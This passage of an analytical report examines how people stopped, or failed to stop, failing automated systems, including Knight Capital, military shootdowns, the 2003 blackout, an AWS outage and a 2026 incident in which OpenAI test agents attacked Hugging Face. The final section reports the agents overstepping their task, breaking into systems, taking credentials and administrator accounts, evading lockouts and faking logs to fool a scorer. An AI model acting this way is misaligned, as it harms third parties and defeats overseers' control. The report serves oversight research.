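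SMARS still contained old code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had once included a counter that added up the shares already traded and stopped the child orders when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of SMARS and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading program at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting in each order) that had previously switched on Power Peg. Knight intended to replace the old code on all eight SMARS servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. From then on, the flag activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

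The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when pre-market orders reached SMARS. By the time the market opened at 9:30, an internal system had sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them to diagnose the fault afterwards.

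When the market opened, seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth kept sending child orders for parent orders that it had already completed, because Power Peg no longer had a working counter. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS, which needed it to stop sending orders.

Senior staff noticed a large volume of positions building up at the opening in an account that temporarily held trades the system couldn't match to an order. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where the new positions came from. The monitoring screen didn't display the account's limit or send automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy, so some of its figures were wrong.

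The technology team searched for the fault while SMARS remained connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Reversing the most recent change is a common and often sensible response to a software fault. However, these servers still contained Power Peg, so incoming orders with the flag now activated it there as well as on the eighth server.

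In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion in unwanted stock and had sold about $3.15 billion in shares it did not own. It eventually lost more than $460 million.

### The price of a minute's delay

A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes averages about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. At that rate, the 380-second response from the invoice example would have cost about $65 million, and stopping after ten minutes instead of 45 would have saved almost $360 million.

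These figures are averages, and Knight probably didn't lose money at a steady rate. Removing the new code caused more orders to activate Power Peg, so Knight may have lost money faster afterward. It may also have incurred part of the loss while disposing of the unwanted shares. But even much smaller losses in the early minutes would have justified disconnecting SMARS while staff looked for the cause.

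An automatic limit could have stopped the orders far sooner. The account that collected the unmatched trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block orders. If the $6.65 billion in positions built up steadily, they grew by about $2.5 million a second and passed the limit in less than one second.

Knight already used automatic shutdowns for certain strategies in one of its trading groups. The SEC also identifies simpler measures Knight could have taken, such as comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it and having a second technician check the installation. Staff also needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The SEC does not explain what finally stopped the orders.

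Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013, *SEC Charges Knight Capital With Violations of Market Access Rule*). It had lost that much about every 70 seconds, on average, during the incident.

### Interacting programs and a broken component

In the Flash Crash, the main programs worked as designed. The fund's program followed volume, the high-frequency traders limited their holdings and the arbitrageurs traded on price differences. Testing any one of these programs alone would probably have found nothing wrong, because the danger came from how they responded to one another. Each firm could switch off its own program, but only the exchange could halt E-Mini trading for everyone.

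At Knight, one component malfunctioned, and testing it could have exposed the fault. Knight also owned the whole system, so it could disconnect it without a competitor's consent. But its staff tried to find the faulty part before stopping the orders, which the exchange's circuit breaker didn't have to do. Disconnecting SMARS would have interrupted customers' legitimate business, and staff may have expected to find the fault quickly. Without a rule for when to disconnect, they had to decide during the emergency whether the interruption was justified.

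The two accidents only partly support the claim that chains are harder to stop. Knight's staff struggled partly because trades from several sources reached one account, which a simpler system might have avoided. But a single program sending orders at the same speed could have lost just as much before anyone reacted. In the Flash Crash, the fall spread from one market to another within minutes because the markets were tightly coupled, yet an automatic pause at one exchange was enough to end the fall in the futures market. The lack of a suitable stop in the right place seems to have mattered more than the number of links.

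### What the investigators could not count

Both investigations established the sequence of events and the mechanism behind it. Without the SEC's work, outsiders would have known that Knight sent a flood of orders, but not that the attempted repair had made the problem worse. But reconstruction is slow. The staff report on the Flash Crash appeared 147 days after the event. In *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the CFTC and SEC staffs pointed to a mismatch between trading that takes microseconds and data collection that was neither standardised nor fully automated.

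Knowing the outcome also makes some warnings look more obvious than they were. The 97 emails would have led an attentive reader to the fault, but the SEC doesn't report how many similar but harmless messages Knight's staff received on an ordinary day. If they received hundreds, it would be easier to understand why they ignored the 97. A company that wants people to act on such messages has to separate them from routine ones, as the experiments on rare faults also suggest.

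Neither investigation can show how often people or programs stop such faults before they cause serious harm. A faulty installation that a colleague corrects before the market opens normally produces no public report. Knight had a smaller accident in October 2011, losing nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used test data to set real prices after a weekend exercise. The firm fixed that system without asking whether others could also send mistaken orders. The SEC described the episode only when it investigated the far larger loss that came ten months later.

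## Accident investigations in air defence, power grids and cloud services

The destruction of an aircraft is irreversible, unlike some mistaken trades, which an exchange can cancel after the market closes. Official inquiries have reconstructed several air defence accidents and a blackout that reached eight American states and Ontario. Amazon has published its own account of a long failure in its cloud services.

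### A Patriot battery mistakes an aircraft for a missile

Patriot is an American air defence system. Its radar tracks objects, its software classifies them, and the crew sees the result as symbols on a screen. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing its two crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found.

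The first component to fail was the Tornado's transponder, a radio that automatically answers a coded challenge from friendly forces. It had probably lost power, and some power failures triggered no warning in the cockpit. The Patriot battery sent a challenge and got no answer, which its software counted as one sign of a hostile missile. The other signs came from the aircraft's flight path, which matched the software's profile of an anti-radiation missile, one that homes in on radar, as the Tornado began its descent. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them, had about one minute to decide, and fired.

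If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But if the object had been a real missile, waiting might have killed them. They had also been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Such training encourages automation bias, though this crew had little other evidence to check the symbol against. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they reached their headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and had no broad view of the airspace.

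The board also found fault with the profile, which covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. A narrower one based on Iraq's weapons might have excluded the Tornado. The battery lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted challenge that all coalition aircraft in Iraq could answer. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but having them would not have helped if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

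On 2 April two Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, The Register (2004) reported. In another incident, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter, and the pilot responded to the machine's error by bombing a radar on his own side.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and published a summary of a classified report. The summary described the operating protocol as "largely automatic", a design suited to heavy missile attacks. But during the 30-day campaign, only nine ballistic missiles threatened areas Patriot was protecting, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. Patriot engaged all nine missiles, almost certainly successfully, and none caused damage or deaths.

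Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is an error rate of about 0.005 percent. But if the batteries fired only at the nine missiles and the two aircraft, 18 percent of their targets were friendly, because almost everything in the sky was friendly. With only nine missiles in a month, the crews also had far fewer decisions to make than the designers had planned for. Under the workload condition, people could easily have reviewed every alarm, but they lacked time and information for each one.

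No one in the Tornado case seems to have broken a rule. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The Defense Science Board wanted to change the procedures to give operators more oversight and control of a battery's major actions. An accident 15 years earlier gives some reason to doubt that this would be enough.

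### USS Vincennes had the right data

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which combines radar, computers and weapons, tracked the airliner correctly from take-off until the missiles hit, but the crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter.

The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares the ship's data tapes with what the crew reported at the time and remembered afterwards.

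| | What the ship's system recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | A civilian code throughout | A military code associated with Iranian F-14s |
| Altitude | Climbing past 12,000 feet | 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots |
| Position | Inside the air corridor, about three nautical miles from its centre | Veering off into an attack position |

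The misidentification of Flight 655 probably started with a setting on one console. An operator had set a device to read transponder codes from the area around the airport in Bandar Abbas, which airliners and military aircraft shared. The area did not move with the aircraft he had selected, so for almost 90 seconds he was still reading codes from around the airport while Flight 655 flew towards the ship. A military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the code he attributed to the airliner. The code appeared once or twice and never returned, but by then the crew were calling the aircraft an F-14.

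The altitude error is harder to explain. As the airliner came within about 15 nautical miles, a petty officer began to report over the ship's internal circuit that it was descending. His screen would have shown it climbing. Navy medical experts suggested that, under stress, he had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed the reports on without looking at the console in front of him, which also showed the climb. He later said he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. One supervisor kept remembering the figure of 7,800 feet, which matches the airliner's altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

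Captain Will Rogers first learned of a possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. During that time his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, one of its guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots was throwing equipment around the control room. The large screens in front of him could not show altitude, so he relied on what people told him. He still used some of the time well, holding his fire at 20 nautical miles, the distance at which he had said he would engage, while the crew kept sending radio warnings. The airliner's pilot was probably not listening to the emergency frequency because he was busy with air traffic control.

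Two to three minutes before the launch, an officer saw that the aircraft was slowly climbing, jumped up and said it might be commercial. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. A crew member had already looked for the flight in the airline schedule, but it had left 27 minutes late. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, the captain judged the same aircraft to be no threat and turned to another one.

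The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the incorrect altitude reports mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have determined the decision to fire, because an attacker could also have been climbing and there was almost no time left. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's computer system alone.

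The investigators were American officers judging an American crew, and they assigned much of the blame to Iran for letting an airliner fly into a battle. *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), from the American diplomatic history association ADST, places the cruiser inside Iranian territorial waters, in pursuit of the gunboats. The pursuit took up most of the captain's attention, so keeping away from the boats would have given him more time to assess the aircraft.

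Still, the tapes are good evidence of how information passed along the chain. An operator misread a code, a petty officer built on the mistake, a senior officer repeated what he heard and the captain acted on it. Each of them treated the previous person's output as checked, much as agents later in the chain did in the AI experiments. Replacing machine handoffs with human ones does not ensure that anyone looks at the original data.

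### Ninety-two minutes without alarms

The blackout of 14 August 2003 began in northern Ohio, where the company FirstEnergy ran the grid. *August 14th Blackout*, the final report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, divides the afternoon into a slow decline, when people could have intervened, and a sudden collapse.

A grid operator tries to keep the system able to survive the loss of any one line or power station. In a simplified example, five parallel lines each carry 80 units and can carry up to 100. If one fails, the other four carry 100 each, which is their limit. If a second fails, the remaining three would have to carry 133 each and would be overloaded. Customers notice nothing after the first loss, but the operators have to act before the next one. The rules in force in 2003 gave them at most 30 minutes.

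Soon after 14:14, FirstEnergy's alarm software froze while processing an alarm. The rest of the control system went on collecting valid data, but no more alarms sounded or appeared on the operators' screens. The designers had not included a warning that the alarm software had failed. The operators expected an alarm if something went wrong, so when they received none, they assumed that everything was normal.

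At 14:41 the main computer running the alarms failed. The system automatically moved that computer's programs, including the frozen alarm program, to a backup computer, as designed, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. With both computers down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take up to 59 seconds to refresh.

The system automatically alerted FirstEnergy's computer support staff to the failed machines. They restarted the main computer at 15:08, saw from its diagnostics that every program was running and believed they had fixed it, but the alarms were still frozen. They did not tell the control room about the failures, and for over an hour no one there realized that the computers were not working properly.

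Organisations outside FirstEnergy had better information. A neighbouring utility called at 14:32 about a line that had disconnected and reconnected, but FirstEnergy had no alarm or record of it. Its operators relied on their outdated picture of the grid to discount such warnings. The regional coordinator, MISO, still received accurate data from FirstEnergy, but its own analysis software was not working for most of the afternoon. An analyst had switched off the software's automatic five-minute cycle to fix an error, then gone to lunch without switching it back on. When colleagues restarted it, it could not produce a solution because its model still listed a line in southern Ohio as working after a tree had put it out of service.

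The grid was secure until 15:05. The investigators simulated more than 800 possible failures from that moment and found none that would have overloaded a line or pushed voltages outside their limits. Then one of FirstEnergy's main lines touched an overgrown tree and disconnected, after which the grid might not have survived another failure. The 30-minute rule required the operators to make the system secure again by 15:35, but they did not know that the line had disconnected. An operator at a single plant, the Perry nuclear power station, noticed voltage spikes and called to report them at 15:36 and again at 15:42.

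By about 15:46, FirstEnergy and its neighbours had begun to understand the danger. The only remedy that might still have worked was to cut off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about 12 percent of what FirstEnergy's customers had been using at 15:00. Nobody did this, and the task force thought it might already have been too late.

The operators had 51 minutes between the alarm failure and the loss of the first main line, and another 41 before it became doubtful that the last remedy would work. In terms of the timing condition, they spent nearly all of those 92 minutes noticing the problem. The 380-second response from the invoice example would have taken about 7% of that time.

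### The cascade

At 16:06 another main line failed, and the collapse began. The power it had carried shifted at once to lines in neighbouring areas that could not carry it. Protective relays, automatic switches that disconnect equipment before it is damaged, cut off one overloaded line or generator after another, and each disconnection changed the load on the rest. The collapse took minutes, and no control room could have analysed each new state of the grid before the next relay acted.

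The relays worked as designed. Each protected one piece of equipment and made conditions worse for the others, much as trading firms did when they paused their own programs in the Flash Crash. There was a good reason not to let anyone override the relays, because a line or generator that burns out takes much longer to replace than a disconnected one takes to restart. As it was, the blackout affected some 50 million people, parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week, according to the task force's *Interim Report* (2003).

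People could also have acted months earlier. The neighbouring utility AEP had found nine pairs of failures that would probably cause a voltage collapse across north-east Ohio, and it shared these studies with FirstEnergy in May 2003. The two companies could not find a change in equipment or procedures that would solve one of the weaknesses, an overloaded transformer, that summer. FirstEnergy's own studies mostly tested single failures. The investigators found no FirstEnergy plan for protecting Cleveland and Akron against the sudden loss of the Perry power station, although the company had long known that this would be the most serious single failure in the Cleveland area.

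### An empty address record at Amazon

In the cloud failure of October 2025, nobody had a comparable chance to intervene before the damage began. The failure occurred at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other companies. *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* region traces it to the address records of DynamoDB, a database on which many other services depend. Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), where they look up a name and get the numerical addresses of machines that can answer.

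AWS updates these records automatically because DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of them. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan that lists which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans. They run independently in separate locations so that the others can carry on if one fails.

The failure came from the order in which two Enactors acted. With invented plan numbers, it went like this:

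1. The first Enactor picks up plan 100, checks that it is newer than the plan in use, and starts to update the records. Unusual delays slow it down.
2. The Planner keeps working and reaches plan 150. The second Enactor takes plan 150 and quickly updates every record.
3. The second Enactor starts a clean-up that deletes plans much older than 150. At the same moment the first Enactor finally reaches DynamoDB's main record and replaces plan 150 with plan 100. Its check has long been out of date.
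4. The clean-up deletes plan 100, which is now the plan in use. The main record loses all its addresses.

Programmers call this a race condition, which means that the result depends on the order in which the processes act. Each step makes sense alone, because an Enactor should retry after a delay and something has to clear away old plans. If the first Enactor had repeated its check as part of the step that changed the record, it would have rejected plan 100.

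The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, so the automation could not repair the record and a person had to restore the addresses. The Enactor ran as three independent copies, but the same bad state blocked all of them. This is the common-mode failure described in the theory section.

The record went blank at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, and new connections to DynamoDB in the region failed at once. Engineers identified the cause after 50 minutes and had restored all the records after two hours and 37 minutes. They spent part of that time repairing internal tools that they needed for the recovery and that the fault had disabled. Some customers could not sign in to the AWS control page either, so a company with the authority and knowledge to shut down or move its own programs might have been unable to do so during those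 hours.

### Twelve hours of after-effects

The disruption continued for almost 12 hours after the addresses were restored. AWS says it ended at 2:20 p.m. the next day.

The first after-effect was a queue in the system that manages AWS's physical servers. This system keeps track of the servers by renewing a kind of lease with each one, which requires DynamoDB. While the database was unreachable, the leases slowly expired. When the database returned, the system tried to renew so many leases at once that renewals timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. The engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and restarted selected machines, and by 5:28 the leases were restored.

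New virtual machines could then start, but another backlog delayed their network connections. An automatic health check tested some of them before they were connected, marked them as failed and took them out of service. It put them back when they passed the next test. This cycle overloaded the checking system, which then removed more capacity, including working machines. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 the engineers switched off the automatic removal, which ended the connection errors it had caused.

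In this case, the stop worked well once somebody decided to use it. Almost all of the two hours and 44 minutes between detection and the stop must have gone on working out which automation to switch off, or on trying other repairs. AWS, whose system failed, does not say which in its account, nor how engineers discovered the blank record or whether the first Enactor's delays had set off any alert. But AWS had little reason to invent such an embarrassing flaw, and many customers could check the times against their own records. The messaging service Signal, for example, was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

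AWS afterwards disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix them. Its load balancers spread traffic across machines, and AWS also decided to limit how much capacity one of them can remove when health checks fail. The limit would give people more time to work out whether an alarm was false, although it would apply either way.

### Chances that people missed

| Case | What failed first | Latest chance for a person to prevent the harm | Time left at that point |
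|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | The aircraft's transponder | The crew's decision to fire | About one minute |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | An operator's reading of a code | The warning that the aircraft might be commercial | Two to three minutes |
| Blackout, 2003 | FirstEnergy's alarm software | Cutting demand after the first main line failed | About 41 minutes |
| AWS, 2025 | Two programs that updated the same record | None that AWS describes | None |

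In the two air defence cases and the blackout, people had easier chances to intervene before those listed in the table. The Tornado board of inquiry found no firm evidence that the transponder had answered any challenge during the mission. A radio check after take-off would probably have exposed the fault while the crew still had time to follow the procedure for flying without a transponder, and the commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended such a check for every aircraft. On the Vincennes, a glance at a console would have shown the aircraft's altitude. In Ohio, the computer support staff could have called the control room and told the operators to stop relying on their alarms.

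Three out of four is a high proportion, but investigators look for missed chances, and after an accident they can nearly always find one.

In each of these three cases, people or software misinterpreted a missing signal. Patriot's software counted the lack of a transponder reply as a sign of attack, and the Vincennes's crew interpreted unanswered radio calls the same way. FirstEnergy's operators took the absence of alarms as a sign of safety. A broken or unmonitored device would have produced the same silence. Designers can reduce this danger by making each working component send a regular signal. If the signal stops, the component's status is treated as unknown and someone has to find out why.

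These cases support conflicting conclusions about whether to trust machines. The Patriot crew trusted a wrong classification, while the Vincennes's officers trusted one another over a correct display. Relying more on human judgement might have saved the Tornado, but it would have done nothing for Flight 655. In both cases, checking a second source would have helped more than a general attitude to automation, provided that source was independent of the first. The Vincennes had one available, but the equipment that would have given the Patriot battery one was still in transit.

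Only the last minutes of the blackout and the moment when the AWS record went blank support the claim that chains between machines are harder to stop. On the Vincennes, the handoffs that went wrong were between people. AWS's engineers could still do a great deal after the harm had begun, because every hour they saved restored service to customers sooner, whereas intervening after a missile has hit an aircraft has no such value.

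The earliest chances to stop the blackout were the hardest to justify at the time. If FirstEnergy's operators had cut off 1,500 megawatts of demand soon after 15:05, they would have left a large part of Cleveland and Akron without power on an August afternoon. If this had prevented the wider blackout, the only visible result would have been the local one they had caused.

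## What the record of AI incidents shows about stopping

When OpenAI's test agents broke into the systems of the AI hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face shut them out without knowing whose they were. OpenAI could have switched the agents off, but it didn't yet know they were responsible.

Two reports published on 26 August describe what happened. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), gives the findings of three outside researchers, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

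### Hugging Face acted first

The agents were taking a test of how well AI models can attack software. Between 11 and 13 July they got into parts of Hugging Face's live systems and copied private code and data. In its first public statement, which Perez quotes, OpenAI credited Hugging Face's "security team and agents" with detecting and stopping the activity, so AI agents also helped the defenders. On 13 July Hugging Face cut off the intruding agents' access and asked Modal, a cloud company, to lock them out of a customer's machine they were using as a base.

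Hugging Face could shut out the intruders without knowing who they were, because cancelling a stolen credential blocks anyone who holds it. But it could end only their access, and the remaining agents kept running at OpenAI. Some of them treated the lockout as a technical fault. METR found that one agent decided to wait for the service to recover because it thought the service was probably overloaded, and another considered making a new key. Even a clear sign that the lockout was deliberate might not have stopped them, since agents had joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task.

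The lockout may also have done less to stop the attack than it seems. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR's analysis ranked as the main coordinators of the attack. METR thinks an outside process probably ended them but doesn't know what it was. The remaining agents still copied source code on 13 July, so losing the coordinators slowed the attack but didn't end it.

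Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's research network led its staff to the test agents, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. When they contacted Hugging Face, they learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail.

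OpenAI therefore took a week from the lockout, and four days from the public disclosure, to identify its own agents.

### Earlier chances to stop the agents

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the attack, and OpenAI's report gives their dates.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
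|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent was using an unauthorised message board, and agents were reaching the internet against the rules | OpenAI mentions no stop |
| 27 June | A security alert led to test agents that were using a message board and probing the research network | The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of a shared software store | Staff took the store offline, rebuilt it and let the tests resume on 7 July |
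| 19 July | An alert pointed to unusual activity in the research network | Staff began to stop the tests five and a half hours later |

The first warning came more than six weeks before the attack and the second two weeks before, so people had plenty of time. The decision of 27 June is easier to understand because the test required the agents to attack software, so staff probably expected some signs of an attack. As with Knight Capital's 97 emails, it would help to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless, but OpenAI doesn't give a number.

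The restart on 7 July was probably the more serious mistake, because the tests resumed before staff understood the fault. Staff had fixed one weakness, and the rebuild had wiped the message board. But although staff had come across the board on 27 June, the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't know about it or understand how important the agents' communication was. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new board.

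### Why about 1,200 agents were hard to supervise

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to test the models' full capabilities. It monitored the models' written reasoning mainly when employees used them for coding, rather than in research tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

METR and Redwood didn't check this claim. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the safeguards and the company's response, according to the summary of the joint report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). An earlier alert might not have been enough, since staff received one on 27 June and let the test continue. OpenAI has since adopted its 30-minute rule for severe alerts, which would have made that decision harder to defend.

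OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 joined the attack. Someone checking each agent separately could easily have missed a plan divided among hundreds. The agents also passed tasks to one another, and no single agent led them. One of the busiest coordinators sent only about 10 percent of the assignments while it was active, so most of the work would have continued if it had been stopped.

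People could in principle have read the messages. At 30 seconds each, 70,000 messages take about 583 hours to read, or roughly five days for five people working around the clock. But the messages were scattered among about 20 million entries in the software store, and most made little sense without context. The logs of what each agent did were far longer. A log of one million tokens, the word fragments that models process, contains about 750,000 words and takes about 50 hours to read. METR had about 1,300 logs, and many were several million tokens long.

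METR's team therefore gave much of the analysis to other AI agents and used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and the team worried that the agents' summaries were too charitable to the attackers. Their experience shows how hard it is to reconstruct such an incident. Live supervision could be easier because a monitor only has to recognise that something is wrong. An unauthorised message board, for example, is reason enough to pause a test.

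Even a complete log could mislead a supervisor who relied on it alone, because an agent can make it look as though it ran one command when it ran another. METR found this in at least 96 logs, about 7 percent of the total. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests of the trick, and the agents reasoned about fooling the test's automatic scorer rather than people.

The agents also had to stop one another from interfering with shared work, so they adopted labels such as HOLD, VETO and STOP. One agent announced a high-stakes step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when no other agent replied in time. Another agent announced a countdown, received no veto and replaced a missing file. The agent in charge of the file later thanked it. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages with cryptographic keys, but at least one agent seems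 to have acted on a signature without checking it.

### Ten days to shut everything down

In the five and a half hours between the alert of 19 July and the first stop, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, including some that belonged to the security tool OpenAI used to monitor its network. The agents also created an administrator account. Staff deleted it more than seven hours after they began to stop the tests.

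Some of the agents active that day ran on a different model from the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. They regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind. Ending an agent's process therefore doesn't make a system safe if the agent's accounts, stolen keys or messages remain.

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July, they reported shutting down all work involving the family of models behind the attack, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July, so stopping everything took ten days. OpenAI is now building a tool to halt tests across the company by type of agent or task, which suggests it had none in July.

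### A count of 1,213 incidents

The best evidence on how often people stop AI systems is the count in Perez's *The Law of Stop*. Perez started with 1,480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by a nonprofit. He used 80 to develop his method and had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex classify the other 1,400 independently. He then excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

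In 972 of these incidents, or 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. Only 32 of the 241 stops came from a technical mechanism built into the system. Companies, service providers, courts and government agencies were responsible for the other 209.

Like accident investigations, the database misses many faults that somebody stopped in time. Suppose people stop half of all faults, but a stopped fault is only a quarter as likely to be reported as one that nobody stops. The reports would then show a stop in 20 percent of cases, which is what Perez found. His figure therefore describes reported incidents, and nobody knows what share of all incidents are reported.

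Deciding what counts as a stop also takes judgement. Perez says that withdrawing a system after the harm is complete doesn't count. In 2016 a security robot at a shopping mall ran into a small child and continued its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but the incident is classed as having no stop. Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian in 2018 is classed as a stop. Both companies acted after the harm, so some of the 241 stops could have prevented only later accidents.

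Claude and Codex agreed on what, if anything, stopped the system in 80 percent of the retained incidents. Chance alone would produce high agreement, because most incidents had no stop. If each model had labelled 80 percent of incidents "no stop" at random, they would have agreed on that label in 64 percent of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46. On whether a stop had been feasible, the models agreed in 60 percent of cases and kappa was 0.32.

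Perez also re-examined 24 incidents on which both models had agreed, mainly difficult or serious ones, and corrected five. He calculated that the share of incidents without a stop would rise to about 86 percent if he settled the disputed cases the other way. The finding that most reported incidents ran without a stop is fairly reliable, but comparisons between smaller groups are less so.

### More autonomous systems were stopped more often

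Perez classified a system as agentic if it pursued an objective over several steps and acted with limited human supervision, as a self-driving car does. Assistive systems help a person make a decision, and the remaining systems are non-agentic. The table combines his figures. The numbers of stops that were available but not used are calculated by subtraction.

| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | A stop was available but unused | Legal authority was missing | Technology was missing |
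|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic | 883 | 155 (18%) | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assistive | 210 | 48 (23%) | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 (32%) | 47 | 5 | 30 |

The share of incidents with a stop rises from the top of the table to the bottom, as systems become more autonomous, and chance would not easily explain the rise (p < 0.001). If autonomy made systems harder to stop, the share should fall. After allowing for the type of harm, the odds of a stop were about three times as high for agentic systems as for non-agentic ones.

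The finding goes against the common claim, but it may have more to do with cars than with autonomy. A regulator can suspend a company's permit to test self-driving vehicles, but most chatbots have no permit to suspend. Some incidents may also be in the database because of a stop. The entry for the self-driving company Pony.ai, for instance, is titled "California Regulator Suspended Pony.ai's Driverless Testing Permit". Perez says he can't tell from the evidence whether institutions are warier of autonomous machines or whether those machines are more dangerous.

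Of the 120 agentic incidents, 81 involved physical harm, leaving only 39 for every other kind of harm. The 32 percent figure is therefore weak evidence about an agent that pays invoices. The models' answers also matched less often on how autonomous a system was than on what had stopped it. Perez settled the disagreements about agentic systems himself, so the comparison depends partly on his judgement.

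Perez found only two incidents in which a system seemed to resist being stopped. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither incident establishes that the system was trying to avoid being stopped. The car, for example, may have been following its ordinary driving rules.

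### What was missing when nobody stopped a system

Perez judged that a stop would have been possible, at least in principle, in every incident. In 632 of the 972 incidents without a stop, one was possible but something needed for it was missing. Of these, the missing element was technical in 30 of the 35 cases involving agentic systems. It was legal in 467 of the 538 cases involving non-agentic systems and in 34 of the 59 involving assistive systems.

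Perez's main example of missing legal authority is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate how likely defendants were to reoffend. Switching it off would have been easy, but no institution was responsible for reviewing or suspending it. The mall robot instead lacked technology that could detect the child in time.

Those 30 agentic cases involved 15 vehicles, eight robots, six software agents and one other system. When a system fails to stop, the missing technology can depend on the type of system. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry that its cameras hadn't distinguished from the bright sky. The car needed better perception, and a kill switch would have helped only if somebody had noticed the lorry and pressed the switch in time. For an agent that has taken over administrator accounts, the missing technology might be a way to cancel all its credentials at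 once.

The figure of 30 out of 35 also leaves out the 47 agentic incidents in which somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. These made up 57 percent of the 82 agentic incidents that ran without a stop, compared with 26 percent for non-agentic systems. These shares depend on the classifications that differed most between models, but they fit the accidents at Knight Capital and FirstEnergy, where staff also didn't use an available stop.

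Deepfakes and other fabricated content account for much of the large number of legal gaps among non-agentic systems. Perez counted these cases as legal gaps because he thought they mainly lacked a legal duty to act and a remedy that works across borders. He also acknowledges in his coding instructions that nobody can reliably screen such content before publication, so a reader could reasonably call many of the gaps technical.

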